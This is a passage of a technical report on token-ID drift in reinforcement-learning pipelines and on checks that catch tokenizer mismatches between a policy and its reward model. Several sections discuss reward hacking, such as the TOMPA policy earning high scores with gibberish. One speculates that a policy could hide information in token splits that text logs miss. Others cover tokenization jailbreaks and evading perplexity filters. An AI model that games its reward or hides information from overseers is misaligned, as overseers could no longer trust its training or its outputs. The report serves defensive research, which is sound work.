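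Drift is mainly a problem for agents. When a policy generates a single response, the trainer can get the token IDs directly from the program that generated them. An agent calls a tool, receives the result and continues, often dozens of times. Most agent software exchanges only text with the model, so each new prompt contains a re-encoded copy of the policy's earlier output. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of the prompt and the response along with the text.

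LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes the training framework Miles, defines token-in, token-out strictly. The full token sequence of one turn, prompt and response together, must be the exact beginning of the next turn's prompt. This also saves computation. A software task may take 30 to 50 turns, and the trainer can process them all as one sequence instead of repeating the shared beginning for every turn.

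Hugging Face summarizes the practice in one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The program keeps the sampled IDs in a growing list. It decodes them only to check whether the policy has called a tool, then discards the text. When the tool returns a result, the program encodes it and adds it to the list, marked as something the policy didn't write and shouldn't be trained on. The rule can't cover an agent that replaces its own history with a summary, because the earlier tokens are then no longer in the prompt. Hugging Face works around this by treating everything up to the last such edit as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows.

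*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for running agents during training, which follows the same principle. The system keeps each message's token IDs and their log-probabilities from generation through to training, and encodes only new messages, such as tool results. Policies trained with it improved markedly at fixing software bugs, but every experiment used this token handling, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

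In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, with more than 300 tool calls in some tasks. After each turn, their program checks whether the next prompt begins with the tokens so far. If a template has trimmed the end of a turn, the program looks for a match after dropping up to 96 tokens from the prompt and 16 from the response. If the text matches but the tokens differ, it keeps the sampled tokens for training and takes only the new material from the next prompt. None of the 1,402 training samples they checked had re-encoded tokens in the part that the trainer learns from. The average gap between the log-probabilities at generation and in training fell from 0.021 to 0.013, but the run with the smaller gap also added a second fix, which makes the trainer use the same internal sub-networks as the generating program did.

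He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that restoring sampled tokens afterwards can itself cause an error. Suppose the policy writes "h" and "aving", and the agent software re-encodes the word as "hav" and "ing" in the next prompt. The policy then writes its next turn after "hav" and "ing". If the trainer puts "h" and "aving" back, the earlier turn is correct, but the trainer evaluates the next turn in a context the policy never had. T1's repair for matching text seems open to this objection, since its zero drift concerns the tokens the trainer learns from and not the context around them. Hugging Face's loop and ProRL Agent avoid the error because the policy generates each new turn from the stored token IDs.

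He and colleagues join two turns only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new training sample. This keeps every context correct but takes more computation. In their coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average was 2.4 samples per rollout. Drift caused only some of these splits, because agents also break the sequence when they summarise their history or hand work to other agents.

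Direct evidence that drift harms training is scarce. *AT$^2$PO* (2026) compares text-based and token-in, token-out training on a Qwen3-4B policy that searches Wikipedia, and attributes the instability of the text-based version primarily to retokenization drift. Switching to token-in, token-out removed a key source of that instability, but not all of it. A tool parser can also change the text itself, so the comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of encoding identical text as different tokens.

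### Text for the reward model, token IDs for the trainer

The rule "never re-encode" is compatible with decoding a response and encoding it again for a reward model with another vocabulary, because the rule applies only to the policy's copy of the response. In the toy vocabularies from the start of the report, suppose the policy samples token IDs 1, 2, 4, 0, which spell "Paris." in an unusual way.

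| Recipient | What it needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's trainer | The tokens that the policy chose | 1, 2, 4, 0 |
| Policy, when it writes another turn | The same tokens as context | 1, 2, 4, 0 |
| Reward model | The text, in its own vocabulary | "Paris.", encoded as 4, 0, 5 |

The reward model returns only a score, so its re-encoded copy of the text never enters the policy's context or update and can't cause drift. Hugging Face's rule prevents an error that occurs when a program keeps only the text and re-encodes it to produce the trainer's tokens.

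If the reward model shares the policy's vocabulary, it can take the sampled token IDs directly, and some training libraries allow this. But two responses with the same text may then arrive as different tokens, such as "Par" and "is" in one and "Paris" in the other, and the reward model may score them differently. Converting the responses to text and re-encoding them always produces the same input for both.

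### How far re-encoding moves an update

The arguments for token-in, token-out don't say how much damage a few changed tokens do. Dong and Qin measured this for single updates. They started from one checkpoint and one batch of eight responses and computed the update twice, once with the tokens as sampled and once after splitting some tokens in two. The text, rewards and advantages were identical. The distance between the two updates, $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, is

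$$c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_1 - \Delta W_2 \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \Delta W_1 \rVert + \lVert \Delta W_2 \rVert\right)}.$$

Identical updates give 0, updates of equal length at right angles give about 1.41, and opposite ones give 2. To judge whether a distance is large, Dong and Qin also computed an update from a different batch of responses to the same kind of task. Their ratio $R$, which has nothing to do with the reward, divides the average distance caused by splitting tokens by the average distance caused by changing the batch:

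$$R = \frac{\text{mean } c(\text{as sampled, split})}{\text{mean } c(\text{as sampled, different batch})}.$$

A Qwen2.5 policy with half a billion parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one random token per response, or about one in 25, gave $R$ = 0.556. This changed the update more than half as much as using entirely different responses would have.

That is a lot for a change that no reader could see, but the baseline, the difference between updates from two different batches, is itself large. Those updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.308, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With batches of eight, much of any single update is noise.

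$R$ rose with the share of tokens split in all four policies:

| Policy | 3% split | 10% split | About a third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Which token the program splits also matters. With one split per response, splitting the earliest possible token gave 0.715 and splitting the latest gave 0.433. An early split changes the context for more of the response, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because $R$ still differed between early and late splits when the same share of the response followed the first split.

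Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When Dong and Qin instead trained all the weights of the smallest policy, the average $R$ fell from 0.764 to 0.511. The distance also persisted under five versions of the training objective and remained substantial when they compared raw gradients, which rules out the optimiser's step rule as the sole cause.

### A shared direction across batches

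If splitting tokens moved each update in a random direction, the errors would largely cancel over many batches. Dong and Qin tested this by taking the difference $d_i$ between the two updates for each batch $i$ and computing

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{mean}_{i \neq j}\, \langle d_i, d_j \rangle}{\text{mean}_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical differences. With a third of the tokens split, $\alpha$ was 0.145. With only the earliest possible token split in each response, it was 0.160. Differences caused by changing the batch gave about 0.01.

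Those values look small, but they matter when many batches add up. The sum of $N$ differences has an average squared length proportional to

$$N\,\big(1 + (N-1)\,\alpha\big).$$

At $\alpha$ = 0.145, the shared part outweighs the random part after about eight batches. When 3% of tokens were split, $\alpha$ was 0.026, which was hardly above the noise. At that value, it takes about 40 batches.

The calculation assumes that the shared direction stays fixed during training. Dong and Qin also found a shared direction at later checkpoints, but didn't measure whether it was the same one. If the direction changes with the policy, the errors could still cancel over a full run.

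### Why a different weighting doesn't help

Trainers often correct for a mismatch between generation and training by reweighting tokens according to their probabilities. The Agent Lightning team argued that such token-level corrections can't undo retokenization drift. Dong and Qin proved a related result for a very small model that stores its probabilities in tables.

The model writes strings of two letters, each of them a or b. One tokenizer has a token for every complete string, so the policy has a single table with four entries. The other has a token for each letter, so the policy has a table for the opening letter, one for the letter after a, and one for the letter after b. Both start from the same distribution, for example:

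| String | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the policy samples ab and the trainer reinforces it with weight $\lambda$. In the four-entry table, the update lowers the score behind each of the other strings in proportion to its probability. Since ba is more likely than bb, it loses more, and their ratio changes:

$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)} = \lambda\,\big(\pi(bb) - \pi(ba)\big) = -0.1\,\lambda.$$

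With $\lambda$ = 1, ba goes from twice as likely as bb to about 1.81 times as likely.

With one token per letter, the same update changes the table for the opening letter and the table for the letter after a. It doesn't change the table for the letter after b, which alone determines the ratio of ba to bb, so that ratio stays at exactly 2 whatever weights the trainer uses.

The two tokenizations can therefore agree only if $\lambda$ is zero. The four-entry table then doesn't change, so the letter-by-letter update must be zero as well. This holds for any weights, including those based on token probability, response length or clipping, as long as ba and bb start with different probabilities. If those probabilities are equal, nonzero updates can match.

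The proof doesn't carry over directly to a real policy, because its tokens share almost all of its weights rather than using separate tables. The only evidence for real networks is that none of the five objectives removed the effect.

### How often pipelines change tokens

Dong and Qin deliberately split at least 3% of tokens in their experiments. To measure how often tokens change without intervention, they counted the altered tokens in the same audit that had found responses cut inside a character. Each of the four policies wrote 2,048 responses in each of three settings: addition, GSM8K school math problems with a chat template, and the same problems without one.

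The smallest Qwen policy accounted for most of the changes. On GSM8K, re-encoding altered 4.1% of its responses without the template and 5.2% with it. In every other combination of policy and setting, re-encoding altered at most 0.39% of responses, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had one altered response in total. Altered responses differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. The lowest share in the splitting experiments was nearly 40 times that.

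Re-encoding also mostly merged tokens, whereas the experiments split them. Of 274 altered stretches, 201 became shorter, as when "T" and "he" merged. Another 65 kept the same number of tokens but with the boundary moved, and only eight became longer. The splitting experiments therefore measured how sensitive an update is to tokenization, but didn't measure the effect of ordinary re-encoding. Dong and Qin tried to test merging directly but found too few places to do it.

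The audit may understate how common drift is in a training run, for two reasons. First, its sampling excluded the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each position, and these would often include an odd opening such as "T". A trainer that samples without this cutoff would probably get more unusual splits. Second, the responses were short, with at most 200 tokens on GSM8K. If 0.08% of tokens changed, a response of 6,500 tokens, about the average length for the reinforcement-trained model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, would contain about five changed tokens. But most policies in the audit had much lower rates.

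### Whether accuracy suffers

Dong and Qin also trained 18 pairs of small policies on GSM8K. Both policies in a pair trained on the same fixed set of responses in the same order, but one used the sampled tokens and the other had a tenth of those tokens split. After 300 updates, the policy trained on sampled tokens was more accurate in 14 of the 18 pairs. The mean advantage in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

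So the policy trained on the sampled tokens usually did better, but the average benefit could be zero. Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gives a firmer estimate of 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6, because it excluded pairs in which the policy trained on sampled tokens ended below 10% accuracy. This removed two pairs, both of which favoured the split tokens. Excluding pairs because one policy did badly makes that policy look better, so Dong and Qin are right to lead with the result for all pairs.

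The noise is large compared with any plausible effect. Between training runs that differed only in batch order, the accuracy gap had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. The test also split tokens at 125 times the highest rate in the audit, and the policies never generated new responses during training. The test gives little reason to expect lossless re-encoding of single responses to measurably reduce accuracy. The effect on long agent runs is less certain, since they offer many more chances for drift and the test did not include them.

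### Could training exploit the choice of tokens?

If the reward depends only on text and the trainer uses the sampled IDs, the policy gains nothing directly from an unusual split. Its preferences can still shift. Treat two tokenizations of the same text as entries in a single table, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. An average update with step size $\eta$ then changes their ratio by

$$\Delta \log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = \eta\,(p_1 - p_2)\,(r - \bar{r}),$$

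where $r$ is the reward for the text and $\bar{r}$ the average reward. If the text scores above average, the more common tokenization gains on the rarer one. If it scores below average, the more common one loses ground. This follows from how often the policy samples each version, and it doesn't require either version to be better at anything.

If a policy split words differently after training, that alone wouldn't show that the new splits had earned extra reward. Reinforcement learning can narrow a policy's choices. On AIME problems, the reinforcement-trained model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* opened 16 responses in 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. But that result is about how responses begin, not how the policy splits the same text into tokens.

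Other parts of the training objective do depend on tokens. Some versions of GRPO divide a response's update by its number of tokens. If a bad response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the text is split into 100 tokens, but only 0.0091 when the same text is split into 110. Splitting words into more tokens would therefore reduce the per-token penalty for bad responses, but it would reduce the per-token credit for good ones by the same proportion. A KL penalty discourages unusual splits because the reference model rarely produces them, so the penalty grows if the policy makes them more common.

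Re-encoding text could also prevent training from fully removing an unwanted behaviour. Suppose a policy sometimes writes an offensive word, usually as one token and occasionally as two. The reward model penalises the text each time, but the trainer always lowers the probability of the single token. Nothing directly lowers the probability of the two-token version, which may even gain some of the probability that the single token loses. After enough training, the word could appear mainly as two tokens. This is an inference from the update rule, and shared weights might well suppress both versions together. With token-in, token-out, the trainer would penalise whichever version the policy used.

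In agent training, drift can change how much a rollout counts. He and colleagues give an example with two rollouts, one with reward 1 that drift has split into three training samples and one with reward 0 that remains a single sample. Averaging over rollouts gives a baseline of 1/2, while averaging over samples gives 3/4. Averaging over samples therefore lowers the successful rollout's advantage from +1/2 to +1/4 and the failed one's from −1/2 to −3/4, although neither did anything different, so they recommend averaging over rollouts. A policy could in principle learn to influence its own weighting through drift. But if drift is equally common in good and bad rollouts, the weighting changes the size of individual updates without giving the policy a reason to drift more.

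Tokenization can affect the reward most directly when a program passes sampled IDs to a reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary. If "Par" and "is" score higher than "Paris", GRPO will favour the split, and nobody reading the responses will notice because the text is the same. The size of such differences is unknown. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found chat models surprisingly robust to unusual tokenizations of their input, which suggests that a reward model built on one may score both versions similarly. But a model that is robust on average can still have exceptions, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them.

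A policy might also encode information in how it splits a word into tokens, and its later tokens could depend on that choice. Token-in, token-out makes training correct, but it would also preserve this information from one turn to the next, and text logs would not record it. Re-encoding would erase it. It is an open question whether any policy has learned to do this, and an occasional unusual split is not evidence that one has.

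Attacks that rely on tokenization alone have been demonstrated only on finished models, with a person choosing the tokens. Dong and Qin cite Geh and colleagues (2025), who showed that a chat model may answer an unsafe request in an unusual tokenization when it refuses the same request in the canonical one. In the April account of TOMPA, a trained policy sent a reward model token sequences that were presumably non-canonical, but their text was also gibberish, so the high scores can't be attributed to the unusual splits. Showing that training can exploit tokenization alone would require training a policy twice against a reward model with the same vocabulary, passing the reward model raw token IDs in one run and text in the other. If the share of unusual splits rose only in the run with raw IDs, and re-encoding the responses lowered their scores, the policy would have learned to exploit the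 tokenization rather than the text.

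## Checks that detect a mismatch before and during training

Before training starts, comparing the tokenizers and scoring a hundred ordinary answers would catch most of the faults described so far. The table gives a possible procedure. Checks whose basis is "inferred" follow from how the software works or from TOMPA's results, and have no known trial on a policy and its reward model.

| Check | Stage | Basis |
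|---|---|---|
| Compare the text behind every token ID | Before | Existing practice when one model drafts text for another |
| Encode a fixed test string | Before | Existing practice in model conversion |
| Hash the tokenizer and template files | Before | Existing security advice |
| Compare chat template output | Before | Existing practice in preparing training data |
| Reject out-of-range IDs | Before and during | Inferred |
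| Score canary answers by two routes | Before | Inferred |
| Round trip through text | Before and during | Existing practice for the policy's tokens, inferred for the reward model |
| Log the reward model's exact input | During | Inferred |
| Measure fluency | During | Tested in studies on prompts and documents, not on reward model inputs |
| Compare with a second reward model | During | Inferred |
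| Rescore shortened responses | During | Inferred |

### Comparing the tokenizers

If the program passes token IDs from the policy to the reward model, the two models need identical token-to-ID tables. If it passes text, the tables may differ, but each model still needs the tokenizer it was trained with, so the useful check compares each installed tokenizer with a trusted copy of the same tokenizer.

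The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, makes the first kind of comparison for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. The code in llama.cpp's *speculative.cpp* compares four things:

1. the type of vocabulary
2. the start and end tokens, and whether the tokenizer adds them automatically
3. the vocabulary sizes, which may differ by at most 128
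4. the text of every ID from 5 to the end of the shorter vocabulary

If any of these differ, the program instead decodes the tokens to text and retokenizes it. A training library could use the same kind of check, rather than a setting, to decide whether to pass token IDs directly to the reward model or retokenize the text first.

The comparison skips the first five IDs and doesn't cover merge rules or chat templates. Its first step, which compares vocabulary types, catches few mismatches because the code stores each type as a true-or-false value, so any two nonzero types count as equal. These gaps are fairly harmless in speculative decoding, where the larger model checks every drafted token, but nothing checks a reward model's score in the same way. A team should therefore run its own comparison on two tokenizers it knows to be different and confirm that it reports a mismatch.

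Equal vocabulary sizes don't show that two models use the same tokenizer. *Using assistant in AutomaticSpeechRecognitionPipeline with different encoder size*, a change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, includes a check that compares only the sizes, although its error message is an instruction to make sure that both models "use the same tokenizer". TOMPA's random permutation would pass this check, as would the two toy vocabularies from the start of the report, which both have eight entries but differ in all eight. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to number eight strings, and only one of them matches a given table.

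Unequal sizes don't prove a mismatch either. In *Speculative Decoding with Qwen Models*, a Hugging Face forum user reports that Transformers rejected two Qwen models for having different tokenizers, although the user had expected models from the same family to share a tokenizer. Padding may be the cause, since developers often add unused rows to a model's embedding table to reach a convenient size.

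Tokenizers with identical vocabulary tables can still encode text differently. If a vocabulary contains "Par", "is", "Pa" and "ris", the merge rules determine whether "Paris" becomes "Par" and "is" or "Pa" and "ris". To tell such tokenizers apart, llama.cpp's *convert hf to gguf update* encodes a fixed string of line breaks, tabs, emoji and other awkward text, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the resulting IDs. The project's workflow file *pre-tokenizer-hashes.yml* checks these hashes whenever someone changes the conversion scripts. A team could compare the IDs that the installed tokenizer and the trusted copy produce for a similar string. The string should include both forms of "é", a superscript, some full-width letters and the name of a special token, because normalisation and encoding can change all of these.

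Hashing the tokenizer file catches any edit, including a swap of two token IDs. NVIDIA recommends checking integrity at runtime, because an attacker can point the program to a different cache directory after someone has approved the original file.

A hash is less useful for deciding whether two chat templates are equivalent. In *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, the developer jybsuper describes trying this while rewriting verl's multi-turn code and finding that small formatting changes gave different hashes for templates that did the same thing. The declared model type didn't help either, because Qwen2.5 and QwQ-32B have the same type but only QwQ's template removes earlier reasoning.

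Comparing what the templates produce is more reliable. The documentation for Chat Bricks, a chat template library, includes a page called *Verification & correctness*, which requires the library's output to match the official template's byte for byte, and then the token IDs to match. Its tests cover conversations with and without system messages, tools and several turns. They also guard against a common error with Llama-style templates, where the template writes a start-of-text marker and the encoder adds a second one.

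### Rejecting IDs that are out of range

Some libraries, such as maxent-grpo in its `maxent_grpo.training.generation.vocab_guard` module, already find the limit on valid token IDs for the model that generates the responses. An equivalent check for a reward model would stop the run at the first ID that has no entry in the reward model's tokenizer. This check should use the tokenizer's table rather than the number of embedding rows, because padding rows have no text.

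Clamping removes this signal, because it converts an obvious error into a plausible input.

If a fraction $p$ of tokens is out of range, the chance of finding at least one among $N$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

If one token in 10,000 has an ID outside the reward model's vocabulary, checking a hundred answers of 300 tokens each would reveal the problem 95% of the time. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the tokenizers match, because a Llama policy's IDs all fall within Qwen's longer vocabulary, and shuffling a vocabulary keeps its IDs in the same range.

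### A canary test

A canary test sends inputs with known results through a live system. For a reward model, it could work like this:

1. Collect about a hundred ordinary answers. Include short and long ones, code, several languages, some wrong answers and one that quotes a special token.
2. Encode each answer with the policy's tokenizer and pass the IDs to the live pipeline as if the policy had just sampled them.
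3. In a separate program, put the original text into the reward model's official template, encode it with a trusted copy of the reward model's tokenizer, and score it with the same weights.
4. Compare the two scores for each answer.

The pattern of differences helps identify the fault, as in this example with invented scores.

| Answer | Text-only path | Live: wrong vocabulary | Live: input cut short | Live: extra start marker |
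|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 15.0 | −16.2 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Short and wrong | 4.0 | −15.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Long essay | 18.0 | −17.9 | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Code | 12.0 | −17.1 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

With the wrong vocabulary, every score drops sharply, and the wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one. Truncation changes only the long essay's score. The extra marker lowers every score by 0.8. GRPO would cancel out this shift when it subtracts the group's average, but a real marker is unlikely to affect every answer equally.

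The two paths shouldn't share code or files. If both load the same edited tokenizer, they will agree on the same wrong score.

Scores from the text-only path and the live system won't match exactly. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that changing the device or small configuration details makes it very hard to reproduce a language model's outputs exactly. A team can set a tolerance for the comparison by running the text-only path several times with the live system's hardware and batch sizes and measuring how much the scores vary.

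A published score would be a useful third reference, but a team should find out which model produced it before relying on it. Skywork's sample code for its V2 reward models lists an expected score of 23.0 for one answer, and the page for the Qwen3-8B version lists the same number. Two reward models with different scales are unlikely to give exactly the same score, so one page may have copied the number from the other.

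TOMPA's starting scores suggest that a canary test would easily detect a wrong vocabulary. In the current version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the untrained policy's shuffled responses averaged about 36 points below GPT-5's answers on the Llama reward model. In the April version, the identity attack also starts far below zero on both reward models.

The gap slightly exaggerates the effect of the shuffle, because an 8-billion-parameter policy would probably score below GPT-5 even with a correct interface. A canary test avoids this problem by comparing scores for the same text.

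The team has to check the scores early, because by the end of training the same mismatch produced scores far above GPT-5's. The team also has to log the raw rewards, since GRPO's advantages would look normal whether those rewards were −18 or +44.

### What a round trip catches

The simplest round-trip test encodes a text, decodes the result with the same tokenizer and checks that the text is unchanged. It catches a decoder that turns `git add .` into `git add.`, or normalisation that turns 10² into 102.

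It can't catch a wrong numbering. Let $E$ and $D$ be a tokenizer's encoder and decoder, and suppose someone renumbers its vocabulary with a permutation $\sigma$. The new encoder applies $\sigma$ after $E$, and the new decoder undoes $\sigma$ before applying $D$:

$$D\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(E(t)))\big) = D(E(t)).$$

A round-trip test, which encodes text and decodes it with the same tokenizer, can't detect renumbered token IDs because decoding reverses the renumbering. Two tokenizers with incompatible vocabularies can also each pass. A tokenizer with a duplicate entry, such as NVIDIA's example in which "deny" and "allow" share an ID, might fail, but NVIDIA notes that an attacker can remap another ID so that the decoded text looks right.

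A stronger test covers the whole interface. It decodes the response part of the IDs that the reward model is about to process, using a trusted copy of the reward model's tokenizer. It then decodes the policy's response with a trusted copy of the policy's tokenizer and compares the two texts.

| Fault | Round trip with one tokenizer | Test across the interface | Canary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's IDs passed without conversion | Missed | Caught | Caught |
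| Two IDs swapped in the reward model's table | Missed | Caught | Caught if an answer contains one of the words |
| Decoder deletes a space | Caught | Missed if both sides delete it | Caught if an answer contains the pattern and the score changes |
| Input cut short | Missed | Caught | Caught if an answer is long enough |
| Ordinary text becomes a special token | Depends on the decoder | Missed if the marker decodes to the same text | Caught if an answer contains the string and the score changes |

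To detect the last fault, the program could count the special tokens in the reward model's input. Any beyond those the template adds must have come from the prompt or the response.

The test between the policy and the reward model should compare text rather than token IDs, because requiring identical IDs would wrongly flag lossless re-encodings. The test for the policy's trainer should compare token IDs.

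### verl's warning about inconsistent tokenization

verl already runs a tokenization check, but it covers the policy's side. An older edition of verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* explains that the library encodes a conversation piece by piece as it grows, and at the end of each rollout compares the result with an encoding of the whole conversation. If they differ, it prints a warning that begins "Inconsistent training and inference tokenization detected".

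Tokens can mismatch even when the text is correct. In an example from jybsuper, a tool result takes 20 tokens when the program encodes it whole and 22 when it encodes the pieces separately, because neighbouring line breaks no longer merge.

The May 2026 edition of verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a stricter check. Before the first rollout, each worker replays a few fixed conversations and compares the tokens at each turn boundary with the official template's output. A difference at a boundary now stops the run with an error. Differences confined to earlier turns only cause a warning, since some templates deliberately remove old reasoning. Users can set the check to tolerate whitespace differences or turn it off.

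A template check runs on a few fixed conversations, so it can detect a mismatch before training starts, but those conversations can't cover everything that real rollouts might contain.

Neither check covers the reward model, so a Qwen policy could pass both while a Llama reward model received the policy's raw token IDs. The new check also skips runs that have only single-turn responses, which is the setting of the TOMPA experiments.

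### Logging what the reward model receives

The most useful thing to log during training is the reward model's final input, after templating, encoding and truncation. The log should include the token IDs as well as the text, because NVIDIA warns that logs containing only text can hide a manipulated tokenizer.

A person who read one such entry would notice a wrong vocabulary immediately, since it affects every response. Rare faults need automated checks. At the rate Dong and Qin found for Llama responses that spell out a special token, someone who read ten entries per training step would need about 200 steps, on average, to find one. A program can run the test across the interface on all 512 responses in every step, because comparing strings takes almost no compute compared with running a reward model.

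### Measuring fluency

If a program has both the policy's response and the text the reward model received, comparing them directly is better than using a fluency measure to estimate whether either looks normal. A fluency measure is useful when the original response is missing, or when the policy has learned to write gibberish and the two texts match.

The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens,

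$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

The model that supplies $p$ should be independent of the policy, and it should score the text that the reward model received.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured how well perplexity filters detect gibberish in prompts. The attacks added a 20-token string, found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to harmful requests. One filter used the perplexity of the whole prompt, and another used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window. The threshold was the highest perplexity among harmful requests without the added string.

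| | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that passed, on five models | 0–1% | 0% |
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged, average | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged, range across models | 2.7–11.1% | 2.5–16.2% |

Both filters caught essentially all the gibberish, but Jain and colleagues think false alarms are too frequent to justify refusing every flagged request. When they also optimised the attacks for low perplexity, nearly all passed the first filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

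The false alarm rate matters less for monitoring a training run. At 6.3%, about 32 of 512 responses per step would be flagged in a healthy run. If the responses are independent, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.063 \times 0.937}{512}} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The team should monitor the share of responses flagged for high perplexity, without removing individual ones. A jump to 20% would be unmistakable, and a wrong vocabulary would presumably push the share close to 100%. Removing flagged responses would bias training, because code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns.

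That study also found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that used uninterpretable tokens, but poorly against readable attacks. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured this weakness on documents written to make a question-answering system give useless replies. The AUC, which is the chance that a random attack document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, was 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 on three datasets. Guessing would give 0.5. On the third dataset, the attacks were more fluent than the genuine financial texts. A perplexity filter would similarly miss a tokenizer mismatch that gave the reward model "allow" in place of "deny".

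Repetition is a more serious problem for detecting TOMPA. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that simply repeating a malicious passage lowered its perplexity enough to escape detection. The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a 50-token piece of gibberish has an average log-probability of −7 per token the first time and −0.1 in every later copy. One copy has a perplexity of about 1,100. Four copies have

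$$\exp\Big(\frac{7 + 3 \times 0.1}{4}\Big) \approx 6,$$

and forty copies, roughly the length of a full TOMPA response, have about 1.3. For comparison, clean documents in the same study averaged 46.6, measured with the older model GPT-2.

This could make a bad run look healthy. At the start, the reward model would receive varied gibberish with very high perplexity. As the policy learned to repeat whatever scored well, the perplexity would fall through the normal range while the reward rose. This is a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues don't report perplexities for TOMPA's responses. To catch this pattern, a team should set a lower limit on perplexity as well as an upper one, check the worst window, and track how much of each response is repeated.

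### Asking a second reward model

Comparing the reward model's scores with those of a second reward model can show whether they still relate to what the policy wrote. The second model should receive the policy's text by an independent path, since both models could give similar scores to the same corrupted input.

Their scores have different scales, so the program should compare how they rank the eight responses to each prompt. If the rankings are unrelated, the rank correlation for one prompt has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$. Averaging over the 64 prompts in a TOMPA-sized batch gives a standard error of $0.38/8 \approx 0.05$. If a matched pair had an average correlation of only 0.2, that would be four standard errors above zero, so a single batch could usually distinguish it from a mismatched pair.

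A team has to measure the healthy correlation on its own models. The correlation Christian and colleagues found is a poor guide because their reward models ranked thousands of very different words, and eight answers from one policy are much harder to rank. If the correlation starts well above zero and falls later, the policy may be exploiting the first reward model rather than a faulty interface. The test across the interface can distinguish these two causes.

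### Rescoring shortened responses

Truncation offers another test, because the identity attack's high scores on the Llama reward model depended on the last eighth of each response. A program could score each response $y$ again after removing its last eighth and compute

$$J(x, y) = \mathcal{R}(x, y) - \mathcal{R}\big(x, y_{1:7n/8}\big).$$

Based on the current version's figures, $J$ would average more than 23 points for those responses. In a run with 512 responses per step, rescoring 64 responses every ten steps would increase the number of scores by only about 1%.

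The program has to truncate the response before applying the template. If it truncated the finished input instead, it could remove the end token, and $J$ would then partly measure the effect of the missing token. Interconnects describes a case in which truncation removed the end token, from which the reward model was supposed to predict its score.

A large $J$ doesn't prove an attack, because a mathematical solution that states its result in the last line may deserve to lose many points without that line. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores for shortened GPT-5 answers, so the normal range is unknown. A team would have to measure $J$ on its own canary answers for each kind of task.

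A small $J$ doesn't rule out an exploit either, because another attack might collect reward evenly throughout the response. The test would also miss a wrong vocabulary at the start of training, when the full and shortened gibberish would probably both score badly. It may detect some exploits a policy has already learned, whereas the canary test can find the fault before the policy learns anything from it.

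## Adversarial training of reward models and limits on the policy

A pipeline can pass every interface check and still reward gibberish. The current version of the TOMPA paper describes a program that submitted the permuted responses as text. If the program did this, any policy could write the high-scoring strings. A team can retrain the reward model on its failures or limit what the policy gains from them. Researchers have tested both defences mainly on readable exploits.

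### How Adv-RM finds bad responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to attack a reward model and then train a new reward model on what the attack found. A high score alone doesn't show that a response is bad, so their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and a second one doesn't. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, and its own reward is

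$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that failing the threshold is always the worse outcome. Bukharin and colleagues put both reward models on a common scale and tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so most of the attacker's reward comes from a low score on the second model. Here are four invented responses with $\lambda$ = 10, $T$ = 0 and $C$ = 25:

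| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | −7.0 |
| Answer without punctuation | 1.2 | −1.5 | +16.2 |
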